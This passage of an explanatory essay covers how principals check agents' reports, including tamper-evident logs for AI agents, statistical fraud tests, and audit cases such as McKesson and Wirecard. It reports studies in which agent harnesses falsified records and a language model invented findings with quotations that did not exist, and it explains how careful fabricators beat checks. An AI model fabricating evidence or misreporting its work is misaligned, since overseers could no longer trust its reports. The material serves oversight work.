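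Somebody also has to check the log against the checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, study a log whose only author may be dishonest. If the author knows nobody will examine an entry, he can change it without being caught. He can also keep two versions of the log and show each to a different person, so the people who hold checkpoints have to compare their checkpoints. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recording system for AI agents, addresses this by having several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it.

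Such checks used to be slow because the checker had to go through the whole chain. Crosby and Wallach arranged the hashes in a tree instead. In a log of 80 million events, they could prove that an event was present with about 3 kilobytes of data, whereas a simple chain might need 800 megabytes. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, also uses hash trees. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9162* describes the system, in which anyone can monitor the logs and demand proof that a certificate is in them.

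None of these methods can reveal an event that nobody wrote down. The forty-first email never had an entry, so leaving it out breaks no link in the chain and contradicts no checkpoint. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another such system, states that completeness is not one of its goals. It guarantees that recorded events stay unchanged, but not that every event reaches the recorder.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on a harness, the software that runs an AI model and records what it does. They gave the harness a hash chain and made it falsify its records as it wrote them. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed as valid all 28 times, but a separate log kept outside the harness exposed every falsification.

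The problem also occurs without sabotage. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used harness. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the harness's records lacked actions that the model had requested. None of the 16 AI agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

Numbering records can expose some omissions. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating failures of AI agents, has independent witnesses number each message on the channels they watch, so that a deleted entry leaves a gap. Depots can do the same on paper with pre-numbered release slips. If the box holds slips 117 and 119 but not 118, someone has to explain the missing slip. But numbering doesn't reveal a sack that leaves without a slip or a message sent on an unwatched channel, because neither gets a number.

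### A worksheet for the record chain

Readers are bad at noticing who wrote the evidence they are reading. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to examine records of AI agents' work and label which of the passages the models cited rested on more than the agent's own words. The models overstated the share of such passages by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points. In a related task in the same study, human readers, judging by majority vote, spotted only 37 percent of the records that the researchers had altered and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the unaltered ones.

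It is safer to work out who writes each record before reading any of them. An overseer can start by listing every step between the event and the headline number. For each step, the overseer notes who makes the record, who could later alter or delete it, and who could reclassify it by moving the item into another category. The overseer then adds any record of the same step that someone else controls. For the depot, the result might look like this.

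| Step | Writes | Can alter | Can delete | Can reclassify | Second record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery note | Supplier | Manager, on the depot's copy | Manager | Manager, by filing it under another month | Supplier's copy |
| Ledger line | Manager | Manager | Manager | Manager, by entering a sale as breakage | Haulage firm's log |
| Month-end stock | Manager | Manager | Manager, by not reporting | Manager, by including spoiled sacks | Physical count |
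| Company total | Head office clerk | Clerk | Clerk, by leaving out a depot | Clerk, by including cement in transit | Depots' own reports |
| "Stocks are adequate" | Director | Director | Director | Director, by lowering the target | None |

The manager controls the depot's records in the top three rows. Even if the delivery notes in his files, his ledger and his month-end figure all agree, head office has only one source. Getting copies of the delivery notes directly from the supplier would add a second source, but only for cement coming in.

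The last column can also be incomplete, because the haulage firm's log covers only the firm's own lorries. If the manager sold 50 sacks privately to a builder who collected them in his own van, there would be no delivery note, ledger line or haulage log entry. Head office could match every lorry to the ledger and still be unable to tell whether the claim "the manager recorded every sale in March" was true.

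The claim that the sheds held 1,100 saleable sacks is easier to settle. If the counters find 1,050 in the morning, that contradicts the claim, provided that they looked in both sheds and nobody removed any cement overnight. A shortage is an absence, like the missing grant for email 23, so it proves something only if the count was complete. If the counters arrive at noon and the manager says that 50 sacks went out at nine, the verdict depends on whether anyone else recorded the sacks leaving.

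Some of these weaknesses are easy to fix. Head office can define "spoiled" in writing, so that the manager no longer decides which sacks count. The manager can send a photograph of the last ledger page every evening, as the paper equivalent of a checkpoint. Head office is responsible for the bottom two rows, which a principal busy checking agents may forget to include. The headline can mislead even when every depot manager reports honestly, for example if a director quietly cuts the target from 1,000 sacks to 800 before announcing that stocks are adequate.

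## Looking for signs of fabrication in the figures

Before sending anyone to a depot, head office can test the figures it already has. This takes little more than a clerk's time with a spreadsheet, and can cover every depot's figures at once. Real events affect many figures together, so a manager who invents one number may have to adjust several others to match.

### Sums that should agree

The simplest tests use arithmetic identities, which are equations that must hold if the figures are right. For example, opening stock plus deliveries, minus sales and breakages, must equal closing stock, and March's closing stock must equal April's opening stock. A manager who reports that 20 customers bought an average of 14.33 sacks each has also made a mistake, because the average of 20 whole numbers must be a multiple of 0.05.

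These tests catch slips well, but a manager who works backwards from the total he wants will usually pass them. The cement manager's ledger balanced even though he had left out his private sale.

Reconciliation is harder to pass because it compares records that different people keep, or that one person keeps for different purposes. If one depot records sending 80 sacks to another, the second should record 80 arriving. If a manager records a delivery of 50 sacks but the accounts department never received a supplier's bill for it, the manager may have invented the delivery.

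### Bunching just inside a threshold

If a reward depends on reaching a threshold, false figures tend to cluster just on the side that earns the reward. Chinese cities had such a threshold for official "blue-sky days", which required an air pollution index of 100 or lower. According to Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*, the environmental consultant Steven Andrews found that Chengdu reported 52 days just under the cut-off in 2007 and none just over it.

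*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) looked for the same pattern in confidential daily readings from 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. City governments reported these readings themselves, and the central government used them to grade local officials. From 2006 to 2010, a city with automated monitors got the full 20 points for air quality if at least 85 percent of days were blue-sky days, and none if fewer than 30 percent were. Between those limits, each extra blue-sky day in a year was worth about a tenth of a point.

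The test compares how often readings fall just below and just above the cut-off. It sorts the readings into narrow bands, fits a smooth curve to the counts on each side of the cut-off, and measures the gap between the two curves at the cut-off. Genuine readings should show almost no gap, because no city can control its air precisely enough to keep pollution just below the cut-off. Ghanem and Zhang applied the test to the concentration of each pollutant instead of the index, because the index formula can create a gap even in genuine data.

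For PM10, the small airborne particles behind about 74 percent of the bad days, 61 cities (55 percent of those tested) had a significant jump in the suspicious direction. Chance alone would have produced about six. Ghanem and Zhang also ran the test at artificial cut-offs above and below the real one, where officials had nothing to gain, and found no sign of manipulation. This makes instrument error an unlikely explanation for the jumps.

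Some bunching has an innocent cause. A city that closes factories late in the year to meet its target will have more days below the cut-off, and those days really are cleaner. Ghanem and Zhang argue that this should produce a hump below the cut-off but not a sudden drop at it, because the weather still moves each day's reading up or down. A sudden drop doesn't show how officials produced it. They may have typed in false numbers or discarded the worst hours as equipment faults, which was possible because a daily PM10 figure required only 12 hours of valid readings.

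The test also doesn't measure how many days were false. In *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*, Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) separately estimated that officials had manipulated between 4 and 16.8 percent of the blue-sky days Beijing reported each year. Similar bunching appeared in pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the people writing the figures were the auditors who were supposed to check the factories.

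### Too little variation

People who invent figures often make them too smooth. Say a depot loses about 10 sacks a month to breakage. If each sack breaks independently, the monthly count should usually vary by about three sacks either way (the square root of 10). The chance that it stays between 9 and 11 for twelve months in a row is about 1 in 185,000. In reality a dropped pallet breaks many sacks at once, which makes such a steady record even less likely.

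The manager may still be honest. He might write off roughly 10 sacks a month because nobody has time to count them, which would make the figure an estimate labelled as a count. Head office should ask him how he gets the number before accusing him.

### Benford's law and where it fails

The best-known digit test relies on Benford's law, which describes how, in many collections of numbers, about 30 percent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. As *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) recounts, Simon Newcomb noticed in 1881 that the early pages of books of logarithms were the most worn. Frank Benford rediscovered the pattern in 1938, and in 1972 Hal Varian suggested using it to look for fraud in data submitted to public planners.

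The law follows from the single assumption that the mix of leading digits doesn't depend on the unit of measurement. Moving the decimal point turns any positive number into a number from 1 up to 10, so a bill for £2,730 becomes 2.73. The base-10 logarithm of the result lies between 0 and 1. Converting the bills into dollars multiplies every amount by the same factor, so it adds the same constant to every logarithm. Any logarithm that reaches 1 starts again from 0.

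If the mix of digits is to stay the same whatever the exchange rate, the logarithms must be spread evenly between 0 and 1, because any cluster would move when the rate changed. A number begins with the digit d if its logarithm falls between log d and log (d + 1). The chance of this is the length of that interval:

P(d) = log₁₀(d + 1) − log₁₀(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

This gives 30.1 percent for 1, 17.6 percent for 2, 9.7 percent for 4 and 4.6 percent for 9.

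The derivation doesn't explain why real data should satisfy the assumption. In *The Mathematics of Benford's Law*, Berger and Hill (2019) describe one way data can come to follow the law. If you multiply enough independent random quantities together, the leading digits of the product approach it. The amount on a bill is a quantity times a price, perhaps with a discount and an exchange rate, so a large mixed set of bills may come fairly close. But they say no simple explanation covers every case.

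Many honest figures don't follow the law. If a depot's stock always lies between 900 and 1,200 sacks, every stock figure it reports will begin with 9 or 1. Sequential invoice numbers, prices set at £9.99 and adults' heights in centimetres don't follow it either. Figures spread evenly over a range never come close to the law, however wide the range is. Berger and Hill list as a common error the rule of thumb that the law applies to any data with a wide spread.

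The test also needs many figures. Among 1,000 bills that follow the law, the share beginning with 1 will usually be within 3 percentage points of 30.1 percent. With 50 bills it can easily be 13 points off, so a single depot's monthly ledger is probably too short to test.

Even a clear departure from Benford's law has several possible explanations. Staff who split purchases to stay under a £5,000 approval limit will produce too many amounts beginning with 4, but so will a depot that pays £450 in rent every week. Journal of Accountancy (2022) recommends the test to auditors for finding irregularities in a company's ledger, and notes that only some of these indicate fraud. The test is most useful for choosing which group of entries to read first.

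### The Chicago classrooms

Few studies have checked whether people flagged by such tests had cheated. The best evidence comes from Chicago, where the public schools used a multiple-choice exam to decide which pupils moved up a grade and which schools went on probation. Teachers and other staff handled the answer sheets before the central office scored them. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched the answers from 1993 to 2000 for signs that staff had changed answers or given them to pupils.

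Jacob and Levitt's first indicator was a jump in scores that didn't last. Pupils who have learned more should keep some of the gain the next year, but a gain from altered answers should disappear. They ranked each classroom's average gain from 0 to 1 in both years, then added the square of the first rank to the square of one minus the second. A classroom in the middle both years scores 0.5. One that beats 95 percent of the others and then falls behind 95 percent of them scores about 1.8.

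The second indicator combined four signs of tampering in the answers:

- a block of identical answers, on consecutive questions, that was very unlikely to arise by chance
- unusually similar answers across the whole exam
- answers that were very similar on some questions but not on others
- pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong

Jacob and Levitt first predicted each pupil's answers from past scores and background so that they could judge which answers were unlikely. A weak class that gets the last five questions right is suspicious, but ten strong pupils who all get the first five right are not.

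Either indicator can be high by chance. Across most classrooms the two were almost unrelated, but the share with a large temporary jump in scores rose steeply among classrooms with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess over the nearly flat trend in the other classrooms to cheating, and estimated that staff cheated in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year. Different cut-offs gave figures from 3.4 to 5.6 percent.

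This estimate depends on the assumption that the flat trend would have continued if nobody had cheated. In spring 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt test their method directly. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how they helped select 117 classrooms to sit another version of the exam three to four weeks after the first. Specially trained staff from the central office ran the retest and guarded the answer sheets.

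They suspected cheating in 76 of these classrooms, including four named in anonymous tips. The other 41 were controls, of which 17 had made large gains without suspicious answers and 24 were drawn at random from the remaining classrooms. In the results below, 15 points is about a normal year's progress.

| Classrooms | Reading: gain over the year | Reading: change on retest | Maths: gain over the year | Maths: change on retest |
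|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers, large gain | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers, no large gain | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tip | 26.2 | −6.8 | not retested | not retested |
| Large gain, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
| Random (both subjects combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The controls make these results convincing. Pupils might have tried less hard on the retest because they knew it didn't count, but the randomly chosen classrooms lost only 2.3 points. Scores that are high partly by luck also tend to fall the next time, but the classrooms with large gains and ordinary answers show that this effect was small. In maths, these classrooms had gained almost as much as the main suspects, so a principal could not have told the two groups apart by their gains alone, but the answer patterns did separate them.

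Jacob and Levitt were testing their own method, but they had classified the classrooms before anyone sat the retest. The results confirm that the method works for extreme cases, since most of the suspects came from the top few percent. They are much weaker evidence about milder cheating. When Jacob and Levitt altered real answer sheets themselves, changing three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, their method caught only 4 percent of cases. It caught just under 60 percent when they changed six consecutive answers for half the class, and 34 percent when they scattered those changes.

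The retest also showed that getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong was the best predictor of a fall in scores. Blocks of identical answers predicted it rather poorly, even though they look damning.

Before punishing anyone, the school system looked for evidence beyond the statistics. It investigated the 29 classrooms with the largest falls, partly by visiting schools and examining erasures on the answer sheets. The student newspaper Chicago Maroon later reported that officials had fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals.

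### How much a flag proves

A fairly accurate test can still flag mostly honest reports. Suppose head office receives 1,000 reports, of which 2 percent are fabricated. Its test catches 80 percent of the fabricated reports and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. The test flags 16 of the 20 fabricated reports and 49 of the 980 honest ones. Only 16 of the 65 flagged reports, or about 25 percent, are fabricated.

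If head office dismissed every manager whose report the test flagged, three out of four would be innocent. But the flags are useful for deciding where to send an inspector. Checking the 65 flagged reports finds 16 fabrications, while checking 65 reports at random would find one or two on average. A clean result doesn't prove honesty either, because the other 935 reports contain four fabrications.

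Head office can make a flag more reliable by setting a stricter threshold. If the test caught only 40 percent of fabricated reports but wrongly flagged just 0.5 percent of honest ones, it would flag about 13 reports, of which 8 would be fabricated. But it would miss the other 12 of the 20 fabrications. Jacob and Levitt made a similar tradeoff. Nearly all of the classrooms they retested because of suspicious answers did substantially worse the second time, but their method misses most moderate cheating.

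A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If its error rates match the first test's, it would also flag about 13 of the 16 fabricated reports but only 2 or 3 of the 49 honest ones. These figures hold only if honest reports that fail the first test are no more likely than other honest reports to fail the second. But a depot that has just moved to new premises may have unusual stock figures, breakages and digits, all because of the move.

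Running many tests and acting on any failure raises the chance of a false alarm. If head office runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, an honest manager has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one. Head office should choose its tests, and decide how many failures will trigger an inspection, before looking at the figures.

### What a careful fabricator can imitate

An agent that knows about these tests can easily beat most of them. It can use a spreadsheet to make the totals balance and to add a realistic amount of random variation. Berger and Hill give a recipe for numbers that follow Benford's law: raise 10 to a random power between 0 and 1. Ghanem and Zhang acknowledge that a Chinese city could have avoided the jump at the cut-off by subtracting the same amount from every reading.

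AI has made plausible fabrication much easier. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) had language models write research papers with invented tables of results. Three doctoral students tried to tell 25 of these tables from 25 real ones, and scored 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The invented tables had convincing headings and row labels, but their numbers were often too regular, and fewer of them were related by the differences and percentage changes that real comparisons produce. A program that looked for such signs scored 0.987 on whole papers by GPT-4o and 0.883 on papers by the newer GPT-5.2. The lower score is still good, but detectors of this kind will probably need constant updating as models improve.

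Digit tests may be weaker still against AI. *Benford's Curse* (2025) reports that language models produce small digits more often than large ones, even in tasks where every digit should be equally common. A model's made-up numbers might therefore fit Benford's law better than a person's.

An agent can also fabricate detailed supporting evidence. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), researchers asked a language model to find errors they had planted in a set of documents. When it received large batches, it returned neat tables of findings with page numbers and quotations, but none of the quoted passages existed. Nothing in the tables revealed this, but anyone could have discovered it by opening the documents.

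It is much harder to invent figures that agree with a series someone else keeps. Ghanem and Zhang used weather station records to check the pollution figures that cities reported. Polluted air reduces visibility, and the station staff who recorded visibility had no stake in a city's pollution score. Ghanem and Zhang paired neighbouring cities in the same province and compared their reported pollution on days with similar visibility, wind, temperature and rain. If both cities reported honestly, the figures should have matched.

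In 9 of the 13 pairs, the two cities' figures did not match, at least in some kinds of weather. Most of the mismatches came on clear days with little wind, when a false report would have been hardest for residents to notice. This method can detect a constant deduction, which the test at the cut-off cannot. It assumes that the same weather means the same pollution in both cities, which may be wrong if, say, one is closer to the sea. It also doesn't formally identify which city in a pair misreported. Later, monitors that sent their readings to the central government automatically made such indirect comparisons less necessary.

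The Chicago method used an outside series too. A teacher who altered this year's answers usually had no control over next year's exam, which the same pupils took in other classrooms. The haulage firm's log could provide the same kind of check at the depot. To match the log, a manager who invents a delivery has to choose a day when one of the firm's lorries really came, and he can only guess which day if he hasn't seen the log.

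Frequent deadlines make figures harder to fabricate convincingly. Ghanem and Zhang point out that cities had to report every day, so officials could not wait to see the whole decade's readings and then smooth out the jump. A manager who reports his deliveries every evening also has to commit to a figure before he knows what anyone else has recorded. If he reports only at the end of the quarter, he has three months to find out and make his ledger match theirs.

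## Obtaining evidence the agent does not write

A principal who doubts an agent's figures should look for more evidence recorded by somebody else, like the weather station's readings and the haulage firm's log. But a letter from a supplier is no help if the manager forged it, and little better if he told the supplier what to write. To judge how independent a piece of evidence is, the principal needs to know who created it, who delivered it and who selected it.

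### Ranking the sources

Head office might test the depot manager's stock figure with five kinds of evidence, listed here from the most reliable to the least.

| Kind of evidence | Example | Creates it | Carries it | Selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | Head office staff count the sacks | Head office | Head office | Head office |
| Automatic measurement | A weighbridge weighs each lorry | A machine | A data link to head office | Whoever placed the machine |
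| Third-party confirmation | The supplier tells head office how much it delivered | The supplier | Post or email | Head office, if it found the supplier itself |
| Physical by-product | Diesel burned by the depot's forklift | The work itself | Whoever measures it | Head office |
| Document supplied by the agent | Delivery notes from the manager's files | The supplier or the manager | The manager | The manager |

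Auditors similarly rank outside sources above internal ones. The PCAOB's standard on asking outsiders to confirm a company's figures, *AS 2310* (2023), also gives preference to evidence that the auditor obtains directly.

Physical by-products, such as fuel use, are often hard to fake, but they rank low because they are imprecise. A forklift burns diesel even when it moves the same sacks twice, so an overseer can't tell from the fuel bill whether a depot holds 1,050 sacks or 1,100. The overseer could still use the bill to catch a manager who falsely claims to have doubled his trade.

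The ranking is only a starting point, because a count on a day the manager picked may be less reliable than a supplier's letter he knows nothing about. A count also can't establish ownership, since a pile of cement looks the same whether the company owns it or is storing it for someone else. To find out, head office would have to ask the supposed other owner.

### McKesson & Robbins

McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, reported more than $87 million of assets in its 1937 accounts, which the auditors Price, Waterhouse & Co. certified. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that about $19 million of this was fictitious. Its 1940 findings, reprinted in *Accounting Series Releases* (1968), divide the fictitious assets into $10 million of inventory, $9 million owed by customers and only $75,000 of cash.

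The company's president, F. Donald Coster, was Philip Musica, who had earlier convictions for commercial fraud. Three of his brothers helped him under false names. One was assistant treasurer, another ran shipping and warehousing, and the third managed the offices, mailing addresses and bank accounts of dummy firms.

McKesson's records showed a trade in crude drugs with seven firms, all of which were inventions or fronts. On paper, McKesson bought the drugs from five Canadian suppliers, which kept the goods in their own warehouses. A sales agent, W. W. Smith & Company, sold the drugs abroad and had them shipped straight from Canada. A Montreal banking firm, Manning & Company, paid the suppliers and collected the customers' money. McKesson's staff therefore never expected to see the goods or the cash, and a steady flow of printed invoices and shipping notices made the firms look real.

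The American Institute of Accountants (1939) described the auditors' checks in a confidential letter to its members. Before 1935, when the drugs were supposedly in McKesson's own plant in Bridgeport, Connecticut, the auditors compared stock sheets signed by employees with the company's stock records but did not inspect the stock. After the drugs had supposedly moved to Canada, the auditors received letters by post at their own offices, in the names of the five suppliers, confirming how much each one held. The letters were apparently forged.

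The auditors did not write to McKesson's customers, because Coster asked them not to. They also thought it unnecessary, since the foreign customers seemed to pay so reliably. Writing to customers was a more promising check than writing to suppliers, whose addresses belonged to the conspirators. The foreign customers were real firms that had never done this kind of business with McKesson, so a letter to almost any of them could have exposed the fraud.

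Price, Waterhouse argued that no practical system could defeat a conspiracy led by a company's own president, and that such cases were too rare to justify the extra cost. The SEC disagreed with those who inferred that only an examination of every transaction would have caught the fraud, because the same staff would have read more of the same false documents. The auditors had already charged 21,000 hours for the 1937 audit. The SEC estimated that they spent about 97 percent of that time on the honest parts of the business, which leaves roughly 630 hours for the two units that contained the fraud and held about 30 percent of the reported assets.

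In the SEC's view, the auditors would not have needed a meticulous count. They had not even questioned the employees who were supposed to have taken the inventory.

The auditing profession changed its rules in 1939, before the SEC had finished its report. Under the new rules, set out in the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948), auditors normally had to attend the stock-taking and satisfy themselves that the method worked, "wherever practicable and reasonable", and they could ask for test counts. The same condition applied to a second requirement, that they write directly to customers whose debts made up a significant part of the company's assets.

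Stock in outside warehouses was harder to check. Auditors could still accept a letter from the warehouse, but they had to inquire further if the stock was a significant share of the assets. The five forged letters show why this was necessary. The SEC wanted auditors to check the reliability of unfamiliar go-betweens by completely independent methods, which at McKesson might have meant travelling to Canada to look for the warehouses.

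### Wirecard

Eighty years later, the German payments company Wirecard reported holding large sums where its auditor could not easily inspect them. Wirecard said that partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines processed card payments on its behalf, and that much of the resulting money sat in escrow accounts, which a trustee holds for someone else. From 2015, the trustee was supposedly Citadelle Corporate Services, a small Singapore firm, with the accounts at the Singapore bank OCBC.

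In February 2016 Wirecard's auditor, EY, wrote to Citadelle to ask what it held. According to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023), Citadelle's director replied in late March that he held no money for Wirecard or its subsidiaries. This was true. EY then asked Wirecard to clarify.

Wirecard's head of accounting said that the reply covered only "direct cash", not "trustee cash", and that EY would surely receive a second confirmation. The same day, Citadelle confirmed that it held the roughly €150 million recorded in Wirecard's books.

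Wirecard had supplied the second answer. *2 men convicted of falsifying accounts linked to collapsed payments company Wirecard* (Alkhatib, 2025) reports that, according to prosecutors in Singapore, chief operating officer Jan Marsalek had sent the director draft wording. The director put it on Citadelle's letterhead and emailed it to EY. A former Wirecard executive told a Munich court that in later years he made false bank statements and balance confirmations himself and passed them to Citadelle, which sent them to EY. The evidence therefore came from the expected sender, but the company under audit had written it.

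Critics asked why EY had not requested documents directly from OCBC. EY cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws and said it was legally required to rely on the trustee.

After newspapers questioned the partner business, Wirecard's supervisory board hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. The *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020) found that Wirecard's bookkeepers had not recorded individual payments into the escrow accounts. Each quarter they took the balance from Citadelle's letter and entered the change as a single sum. KPMG found that the books matched the letters, but this proved nothing because the bookkeepers had copied the balances from the letters.

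For 2016 to 2018, KPMG could trace €85 million of the partners' payments to accounts at Wirecard's own bank. It had no bank statements for the other €1 billion or so. Wirecard said this was because the trustee, Citadelle, had resigned and no longer answered inquiries. A new trustee had supposedly moved the money to two other banks in December 2019. In March 2020, KPMG staff visited a branch of one of these banks, where an employee told them that the balances belonged to Wirecard. KPMG still wanted written confirmation from the department that handled such inquiries, but had not received it when it reported in April.

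Requests for documents also gave Wirecard's staff a reason to forge them. KPMG asked to see the head of accounting's authorisation for a €50 million payment that had supposedly come from an escrow account. The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022) describes evidence that he forged papers about the payment and that these papers then went to KPMG and EY. He denied any part in the wider fraud.

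KPMG concluded that it could not establish whether the partner revenues existed. A few days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) described the same revenues as "verified" by the standard of an ordinary audit.

On 18 June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion was missing, and it collapsed a week later. All the financial documents about the accounts proved to be forgeries, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*.

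Citadelle's director received ten years in prison for 13 false letters covering more than €1.1 billion, and a businessman who instigated five of the letters received six and a half years. The Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026) reports that both said they would appeal. In Munich, the presiding judge said in September that the court had found no sign of a real partner business, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, maintains that the business was real and that others stole the proceeds. The verdict is expected on 14 January, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

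An outsider who signs a false confirmation may be careless rather than dishonest. The director's brother, who ran another Singapore company, was jailed for signing letters to Wirecard without the diligence the law required, as the Singapore Police Force's *Director Convicted And Jailed Four Weeks For Failing To Use Reasonable Diligence* (2024) reports.

### What auditors must now do with confirmations

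In the United States, the PCAOB replaced its standard on confirmations partly because its inspectors kept finding problems. The Federal Register (2023) mentions enforcement cases against auditors who failed to control the confirmation process. The new standard, AS 2310, applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

The auditor must choose the items to confirm, send each request directly to the outsider and receive the reply directly. If the reply goes to the company first, the auditor must ask the outsider to send it again. Signs of interception include a reply that comes from a different address, has no signature or lacks a copy of the original request. An oral answer does not count, so the bank employee's assurance to KPMG would not have met this rule.

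An auditor who uses an online service to carry the messages must find out whether the service's protections against interception work and whether the company could override them, for example because it owns part of the service. If the company could override them, the auditor is not allowed to use the service.

For cash held by others, the auditor must either get a confirmation or look directly at information that a knowledgeable outsider maintains, such as the account on the bank's secure website. If neither works, the auditor needs other evidence. A "negative" request, which asks for a reply only if the figure is wrong, is never sufficient evidence by itself, because a missing reply does not show agreement.

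These rules would probably have stopped some frauds, but controlling the mail would not have exposed Wirecard, because EY did write to the trustee and the trustee wrote back. The PCAOB also requires auditors to consider what they know about an outsider's motives and objectivity, and to reconsider a reply when they learn something that contradicts their view of the outsider. Citadelle gave two incompatible answers in one month, which should have counted heavily against the second answer.

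The standard also notes that a blank form, on which the outsider fills in the balance, may give more reliable evidence than a form with the balance already printed. A blank form helps when the outsider would otherwise sign without checking, but it does little when the company has told the outsider what to write.

### Automatic air monitors in China

After cities' pollution readings had bunched suspiciously just below the cut-off for years, China introduced monitors that sent readings to the central government automatically, so the figures no longer came from officials with a reason to make their city look good. Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the change to estimate how much the cities had been under-reporting.

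Greenstone and colleagues compared the PM10 concentrations reported just before and just after each city switched reporting systems, in 654 comparisons. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Actual pollution should not jump on the day a city changes its reporting system, so any sudden jump in the figures should come from the system. Because cities switched on different dates, one nationwide event, such as a cold winter, is unlikely to explain the result.

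Reported PM10 rose by 35 percent immediately after automation and stayed higher. Satellite measurements of haze showed no matching jump. If the new figures were right, the old ones had been about 26 percent too low (100 compared with 135).

Greenstone and colleagues infer that cities had been under-reporting pollution, and more so where incomes were lower and actual pollution was higher. Internet searches for face masks and air filters also rose after automation, which suggests that residents had been buying too little protection because they believed the old numbers. The jump in reported pollution cannot show how much of the error was deliberate, because automation could also correct bad measurement. But it reflects false reports on all days, not just days near the cut-off.

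An agent can still interfere with an automated monitor by influencing where it is placed or by tampering with it. A monitor measures only the air that enters it, so a station in a park may give good readings in a polluted city, and officials can improve them further by spraying water on the surrounding streets. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an got into a monitoring station with a key that one of them had secretly kept, and blocked the air sampler with cotton gauze. The data link worked properly, but the readings it transmitted were of air that had passed through the gauze. China's Supreme People's Court later published the officials' conviction as a guiding case for other courts.

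### Night-time lights and dictators' growth figures

Some figures can't be measured by installing a monitor. National income, for example, is the sum of millions of transactions, and the government usually compiles it. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Luis Martínez (2022) instead used a physical by-product of economic activity, the light that satellites record from countries at night. Growing economies tend to get brighter because they have more street lamps, shops and houses with electricity.

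Martínez asked whether the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, because lights are far too noisy to show each country's true growth. Suppose that 10 percent more light goes with 3 percent more output everywhere. An honest government will report 3 percent growth, while a dictatorship that multiplies its true growth by 1.35 will report 4.05 percent. In general, if output grows by β percent for each 1 percent of extra light and the government exaggerates growth by a share σ, the reported figure grows by β(1 + σ) percent. A steeper slope of reported growth against light in autocracies is a sign of exaggeration.

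Using data from 1992 to 2013 and an index of political freedom, Martínez found that the slope did rise as countries became less free. He estimated that the most authoritarian governments overstated yearly growth by as much as 35 percent. That is a proportion of the growth rate, so a country that actually grew by 4 percent would report 5.4 percent. The error accumulates, so after twenty years at those rates the reported economy would be about 31 percent larger than the real one.

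Economic differences between autocracies and democracies could explain the result. If more of autocracies' growth comes from oil, for example, their output may rise without the country getting much brighter. Martínez tested this by letting the link between light and output vary with many other characteristics, including economic structure and level of development, and the difference between autocracies and democracies remained.

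No list of characteristics can be complete, so Martínez's evidence about motives matters more. Poor countries can borrow cheaply from the International Development Association, part of the World Bank, but may lose this right when their income passes a threshold. A government below the threshold therefore has a reason not to report too high an income. Martínez found that the extra growth in autocracies appeared only after countries had become ineligible. It was also concentrated in investment and government spending, for which statisticians depend heavily on information from the government. A difference in street lighting or industry would not easily explain either pattern.

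The estimate still uses democracies as the baseline, so if they exaggerate too, the true overstatement in autocracies is larger. The estimate is also an average, so it cannot establish that a particular government lied in a particular year.

### Three questions about any source

The night-lights study had an advantage over both groups of auditors. The governments did not choose the satellites, had no access to them, and did not know, when they published their figures, that an economist would later compare those figures with the satellite data. A principal can ask of any source whether the agent chose it, whether the agent has access to it, and whether the agent knew when someone would consult it.

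| Source for the depot's stock | Did the manager choose it? | Can he reach it? | Does he know when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A builder he suggests as a reference | Yes | Yes, by telephone | Probably |
| A weighbridge at his gate | No | Yes | Yes, it is always on |
| A stock count announced a week ahead | No | Yes, he can borrow sacks | Yes |
| A supplier that head office finds and rings without warning | No | Only if they have an understanding | No |

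Once an agent learns how the principal is checking, it can change what the check finds. If the World Bank based its lending on night-time brightness, governments could leave lights on to influence its decisions.

Each "yes" suggests a fix. Head office can choose the builder from a trade directory, keep the only key to the weighbridge, and check for tyre tracks that bypass the weighbridge. If it suspects that managers lend each other sacks, it can send people to count the sacks at neighbouring depots on the same morning, without warning either manager.

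## Choosing what to re-measure and how much

Counting sacks and ringing suppliers takes much longer than reading a ledger, so head office can seldom check every entry. It has to re-measure some entries and judge the rest by them. If it chooses entries at random, it can calculate in advance how likely it is to find a false one.

### How many items to check

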